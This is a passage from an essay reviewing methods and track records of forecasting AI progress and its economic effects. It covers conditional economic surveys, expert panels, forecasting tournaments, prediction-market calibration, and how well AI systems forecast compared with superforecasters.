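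These results can't be read as probabilities. The facilitators designed the game, ruled on what happened in it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could have skewed the stories. The rules give each team its own conditions for victory, which encourages racing. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, though they later found the game's pace surprisingly accurate. The players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

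The players' refusal to delay is still striking, because many of them knew about AI's dangers and discussed them during the game. But real executives might be more careful, since a bad outcome in a game hurts nobody. They would also face pressures that the game leaves out, such as lawsuits and worried employees.

Role-play is more useful for discovering problems than for measuring them. For example, a team that spends the whole game on research and then loses everything to a thief has exposed a weakness that planners can look for in real companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an earlier paper on the same game, similarly lists finding critical decision points and research gaps among its aims, along with teaching.

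### Forecasts that assume a scenario

A conditional forecast can give a reliable number for jobs or economic growth, which a story or a game cannot, because the forecaster assumes that a scenario has come true and estimates what would follow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports such forecasts for the United States, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

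The survey described three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- With rapid progress, it outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

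An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. These were the economists' median forecasts for the US economy:

| Outcome | Recent value | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
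| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Even with rapid progress, the economists expected changes with precedents in American history. The most common reason they gave was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. Karger and colleagues also raise the possibility that the economists' forecasts stayed too close to past values because the survey displayed historical data prominently. With rapid progress, the AI specialists forecast faster growth than the economists did, at 5.3% a year, but no group forecast anything near the 30% that some writers have discussed.

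The researchers attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. They compared labor force participation under rapid progress (55.0%) with participation under slow progress (59.2%). The difference of 4.2 percentage points, applied to 270 million people, is about 11 million, which they rounded down. This is only a rough estimate of AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

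Part of the slow scenario already looks dated because, according to METR's November figures, the best models can complete well-defined, week-long programming tasks about half the time.

### What the economists disagree about

Two people can disagree about future growth because they expect different AI progress or because they expect different effects from the same progress. Suppose two economists both forecast growth of 2.5% without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 3.0%, and the difference comes entirely from their expectations about AI. If both give it a 10% chance but one forecasts higher growth than the other in the same scenarios, they disagree only about the economics.

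Karger and colleagues divided the variance in economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into three sources. For economic growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about AI progress itself. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about participation at a given level of AI progress accounted for 39.7%, and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2%. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects, contrary to what Cunningham argued in 2025.

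The contrast is less decisive than it appears from these numbers. The median economist expected rapid progress to raise growth in 2030 by only 0.8 percentage points, from 2.5% to 3.3%, so even large disagreements about the probability of rapid progress hardly change the forecast. The middle half of economists put that probability between 6.7% and 20%, a range that changes expected growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so economists who disagree about which of the two is more likely can appear to disagree about the effects of AI progress instead. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have imagined different capabilities when they read the same description.

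The survey also asked what effects six policies would have, which is closer to what a government needs to know. Economists expected a program to retrain displaced workers to raise growth in 2030 by 0.1 percentage points and labor force participation by 0.5 points. They expected a universal payment of $1,000 a month to leave growth unchanged and lower participation. About 72% of the economists supported the retraining program. A federal job guarantee had the support of 14% of economists and 57% of the public.

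### Gruetzemacher's combined framework

Karger's group chose its scenarios first and then asked for numerical estimates. In 2019, Gruetzemacher proposed building scenarios from forecasts, using a method he calls judgmental distillation mapping. Forecasters collect statistical trends, patterns in patents and papers, and experts' opinions. From these they draw a map of perhaps 6 to 20 future technologies, with arrows from each technology to those that depend on it. They forecast directly when the nearest technologies will arrive, giving a range of dates with probabilities. For the more distant ones, experts judge how each depends on the others, and a computer simulates the map many times to calculate the dates.

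Suppose an AI system that can run a hospital ward needs a reliable planning method and a cheap robot, plus a year to combine them. The method and the robot each have a 50% chance of arriving in two years and otherwise take six. If their arrival times are independent, the complete system has only a 25% chance of arriving in three years and a 75% chance of taking seven. Someone asked directly when the ward system will arrive might easily overlook that it has to wait for the slower part.

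The map covers only technology, so planners use it to write scenarios that add politics, economics and social change. They can explore these scenarios further in a role-play game. What they learn helps them choose the questions for the next round, perhaps a year later.

The framework's main advantage is that people can see which near-term forecast a distant one depends on, and revise both if the near-term one turns out wrong. But it needs many experts and a skilled team, and the team's judgment affects the map at every stage. It was also untested when Gruetzemacher proposed it. He suggested including questions that would resolve within one to three years, so that forecasters could check the method before relying on its long-range results.

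### What researchers wanted in 2020

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a Delphi study to decide what the field should work on. They invited 32 experts. Fifteen suggested questions and methods, and 12 of them then rated the suggestions from 1 to 5.

The experts rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with an average of 4.62, followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision-makers, at 4.54. Among methods, they rated combinations of statistics and expert judgment highest, at 4.52. Scenario analysis scored 3.59. Role-play scored 2.91, the second-lowest of all the methods, although they considered it one of the easier ones to carry out.

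The exact order means little because only eight people rated each of the top two questions, and one person changing one answer by a single point could have reversed them. Most of the 15 experts also belonged to the community around LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI, according to the announcement of *Forecasting AI Progress* posted there. Economists or government planners might have ranked scenarios higher.

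### The gaps that remained in 2026

Six years later, much of the validation that those experts wanted was still missing. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, calls the methods for forecasting AGI immature. (Language models drafted most of the report, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised the text.) Too few long-range forecasts have resolved for anyone to judge their calibration. Forecasters also lack tests that new AI models don't quickly master, continuous information about what those models can do, and independent checks of the most influential forecasting models. METR's work at Anthropic later in the year filled only part of this gap.

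The RAND researchers found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. They consider this agreement stronger evidence than any one method provides. However, forecasters follow the same news and read one another's work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were fully independent. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the remaining disagreement, but people with similar training looking at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

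RAND's main advice is to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and to ask how the outcome would change under different policies. It also recommends that governments decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans. One example is the arrival of an AI system that can complete a several-week software project on its own.

Such a trigger needs to specify the kind of project and how often the AI must succeed. According to METR's November figures, the length of project that the best models could complete with 50% success had to double about twice more to reach four weeks. Redwood Research's estimate for easily checked tasks implies that the models had probably passed the trigger already. Without a more exact definition, a government could spend months arguing about whether the event had happened.

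## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

The shortage of resolved long-range forecasts that RAND's researchers describe extends beyond AI. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the grant maker Open Philanthropy searched for old forecasts made ten or more years ahead to assess their accuracy. He concludes in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that it is hard to learn much from them.

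Many forecasts about AI were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that automation would produce "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 cannot be checked because it gives no criteria for such machines. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 was specific enough to check, and it was slightly too high. Even precise forecasts usually lacked probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. Few organizers compared their forecasters with a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, so a good result might only mean that the questions were easy. Most organizers also had no plan to check the answers later, which gave forecasters little reason to take care.

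### A 25-year test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did ask questions that others could score. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last answers came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, calculated these average Brier scores, where lower is better:

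| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same probability for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

The last column shows the score of a hypothetical forecaster who knew how often such changes would happen overall but not where. Both groups did better than this forecaster on both subjects. Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors also grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

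The evidence is thin. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998 just after India did. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Most took an hour or two, and they used a scale with steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

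The study is good evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible. It gives much less reason to expect accurate forecasts about AI, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Fewer than a quarter of the borders and nuclear programs they asked about changed in 25 years.

### Early dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. The dates were often 50 years apart.

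Two popular jokes about AI predictions have been tested against a database of past predictions. One is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. This joke is unfair, since only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be tested fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The other is that AI is always about 20 years away, which is close enough to seem important but too far off to embarrass the predictor. This has a little more support, since 21 of 62 supposedly expert predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

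Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used to identify experts recorded how someone had reached a prediction. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers were clearly more optimistic, though the numbers are small.

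Many early predictions about AI gave dates that turned out to be too soon. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests two reasons why predictions might lean early: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

But past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive could only have been proven too early, because it doesn't exist yet. Simon's prediction of 1985 has failed, while a prediction of 2090 can't yet be checked. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the 2090 prediction will have been 60 years too late, a bigger error than Simon's. The early failures are therefore a reason to distrust confident dates, but not to assume that AI forecasts are generally too early. Forecasts that AI will have a particular skill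 by a particular year are a better test, since AI could gain the skill earlier or later than predicted.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated extinction risks, also included many questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had almost identical accuracy overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

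On AI, however, the experts did better than the superforecasters, though neither group did well. These are the probabilities that each gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
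| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and experts predicted a lower price than superforecasters did. Because experts were more optimistic about both AI and climate technology, their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

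Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Each group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

Short-term records can make people who dismiss the risk of a rare disaster look more accurate than people who estimate it correctly. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always answers 0% will have a better record than one who always answers 2% until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. Even then, their Brier scores barely differ. Over 50 years with one catastrophe,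 the forecaster who answers 2% averages 0.0196 and the one who answers 0% averages 0.0200.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about the risk of extinction. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

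### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who expected fast progress did better on capabilities. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had heard of it through the site's newsletter or social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and many were early in their careers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

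| Measure | Value at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts set the level of 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
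| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(Some respondents answered before a new OpenAI model raised the starting scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.)

On the benchmarks, the forecasts were close in two cases, too low in two and too high in one. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publicizing high scores on Cybench, because such scores would suggest that a model was dangerous. The suspicion that companies would play down danger may also have affected forecasts of OpenAI's safety ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. A model could reach the high rating either by inventing a new kind of threat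 or by giving meaningful uplift to people with only basic training. Many respondents had thought both unlikely, and they were wrong about the second.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the true figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew 4.8-fold. The respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone, but they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

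In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance. This was despite a year of fast progress, which makes people who always expect fast progress look more accurate, just as a slow year would have done for skeptics. Someone can reasonably expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are a long way from human-level AI.

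### Forecasts for 2026

By 2026 many forecasts had fallen well behind. Todd compared his own and other people's with what had happened by October. These are the clearest cases:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
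| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast scores on the two benchmarks as a member of the LEAP panel in the summer of 2025, and most panelists expected lower scores than he did. Half a year earlier, AI Digest's respondents had less information but still forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. The jump was therefore foreseeable, at least by people inclined to expect it.

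Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its older trend, and he judged progress by percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial, and a model that has made the first may soon make the second. He believes he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 still seemed on course in October, but his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high.

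The largest miss was in mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave about 2054 as their median date for AI solving a famous open problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

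Armstrong and Sotala warned in 2012 that it is especially hard to predict when such events will happen. They distinguished progress by "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work, from progress by insight, and noted that mathematicians rarely try to predict when a major problem will be solved. The researchers' answer of 2054 may have reflected their inability to see how it would happen more than a forecast of when. Todd similarly expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

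Two sources that many people had dismissed as hype came closer. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*. At that pace, an event the scenario places 12 months after its publication would happen after 13 to 17 months. This estimate comes from the people who wrote the scenario, who have to judge which real events match those in the story. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

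AI company leaders have predicted progress somewhat too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took between six and 18 months. This helps correct the common view that their claims are empty, but nobody has scored a complete list of their statements. Most of those statements are loosely worded and lack probabilities, and readers tend to remember the striking ones, which are problems Muehlhauser also found with old forecasts.

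### Little change in the wider economy

Todd and most other forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. In early 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

This success should count for less than the errors, because GDP and employment in a large country seldom change suddenly. Anyone who predicted no dramatic change would have been right in most years, with or without AI. Still, the forecast ruled out mass unemployment by 2026, which a few people had expected.

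Fast growth in AI revenue is also compatible with a small effect on the economy. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July is about a third of 1% of America's roughly $30 trillion GDP, and many of their customers are in other countries. Revenue could double again and still be hard to see in national statistics. That would change if the growth continued for several more years, so economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050 remain untested.

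An older tournament on Metaculus, a website where volunteers compete to make accurate forecasts, showed a similar split between capabilities and other measures. Open Philanthropy analyzed the tournament's AI questions and found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers, and to a lesser extent economic measures.

### Many errors or one?

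When 20 forecasts are all too low, their errors share causes, so they are weaker evidence of a bias than 20 independent errors would be. If AI improves faster than people expect, mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue will all exceed their forecasts.

If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models helped to cause all four, so the chance implied by the superforecasters' beliefs was surely much higher, though at most 2.3%, the probability they gave to the least likely outcome.

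Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* errors all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information about the average error as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecast errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent errors (20/10.5). With a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much as four. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be small because most of the forecasts concern models from the same few companies in the same few years.

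Earlier, in a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed those predictions after ChatGPT appeared and judged that, overall, the researchers had got the pace about right. This suggests that experts don't always underestimate AI progress.

On the other hand, forecasters have had several separate chances to learn. In 2022 they underestimated how fast language models would improve. In the summer of 2025 they underestimated the following year's progress, and in the summer of 2026, when the earlier surprises were well known, they underestimated progress in mathematics. These look like two or three surprises rather than 20, which is enough to take seriously. But some of the specialists Alexander consulted don't agree that there is a problem to explain.

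The choice of examples also exaggerates the pattern. People remember the mathematical results that nobody foresaw, but rarely write about achievements that forecasters expected in 2026 and that still haven't happened. The fairest evidence comes from questions that the organizers fixed in advance, such as those in the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel. The capability forecasts on those questions were still mostly too low.

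### A million forecasts

Large groups of forecasters are generally well calibrated. In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a study in *PNAS* of about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a probability. The study's main result, as quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), is that events with a forecast probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. According to an earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, forecasts are already well calibrated early on, when little information is available.

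The averages do not show errors in particular fields. Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew on the science site Hayadan, reports that the forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

The result for technology can be consistent with the record on AI, because technology is a much wider category. The carbon-capture forecasts of 2022, for example, were also too high. Many market questions may also be about whether a company will launch a product by some date, and companies are often late. A product can miss its launch date and still do better on a benchmark than expected. Raising every technology forecast to correct for the recent errors about AI would therefore make many of those forecasts less accurate.

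Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that a market can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it gives both teams a 50% chance in every match. The same concern applies to the headline result, so a planner also needs to know how far the forecasts differ from the base rate, and whether they do so in the right cases.

### AI systems as forecasters

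AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on ordinary questions. The main comparison is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About half a year ago, the best systems were still behind. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median.

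The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Comparing its accuracy with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference, but it doesn't show that there is none.

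ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from data series such as share prices, and 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on these in early results. It takes other questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on these too.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters mostly worked alone, although they do better when they discuss questions and update their answers. AI systems might also just copy the market price. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had access to.

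*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether forecasters on ForecastBench beat the market price they started from. By August 11, 2026, none of the 527 had reliably done so. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The system may not add much to a market price, but neither did the superforecasters under these conditions. Copying can't explain the results on data series, which have no market price to copy.

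Open competitions provide similar evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still clearly beat the bots in Metaculus's own tests in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are not strict tests of people against machines. He works with a company that makes one of the systems, and a year earlier he had thought AI couldn't compete. He thinks AI's main advantage over people is its speed and capacity. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour, and the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

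These systems have not solved the problem of forecasting AI. They too gave low odds to a Millennium Prize problem being solved in 2026, possibly because they rely on historical base rates even more than people do. Base rates help with forecasting elections and share prices, but not unprecedented events.

AI models also have difficulty forecasting scientific progress in general. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether a described advance would happen, it was right only 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. It also dated the advances nine and a half months too late on average. However, the researchers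 asked only for the dates of advances that had already happened, which left out slower ones, so even a forecaster with no bias toward late dates would have looked late. The tested models are also older than the systems that now lead ForecastBench.

Governments and companies often need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they take a particular action. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind superforecasters.

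A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster says, accurately, that hospitals will have more sepsis deaths if they buy an alert system than if they don't. This may be because the hospitals that buy one are those that already have many sepsis deaths. To learn the alert system's effect, the forecaster has to compare hospitals that are alike in other ways, which means considering many combinations of circumstances. People would find that exhausting, but an AI system can do it with a little more computing time.

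Forecasts about the effects of a decision are harder to check, because nobody can rerun a year with a different decision. The Institute's researchers are therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes. This should show whether a system can distinguish a cause from a coincidence within the game, but researchers can't confirm the result the same way in the real economy.
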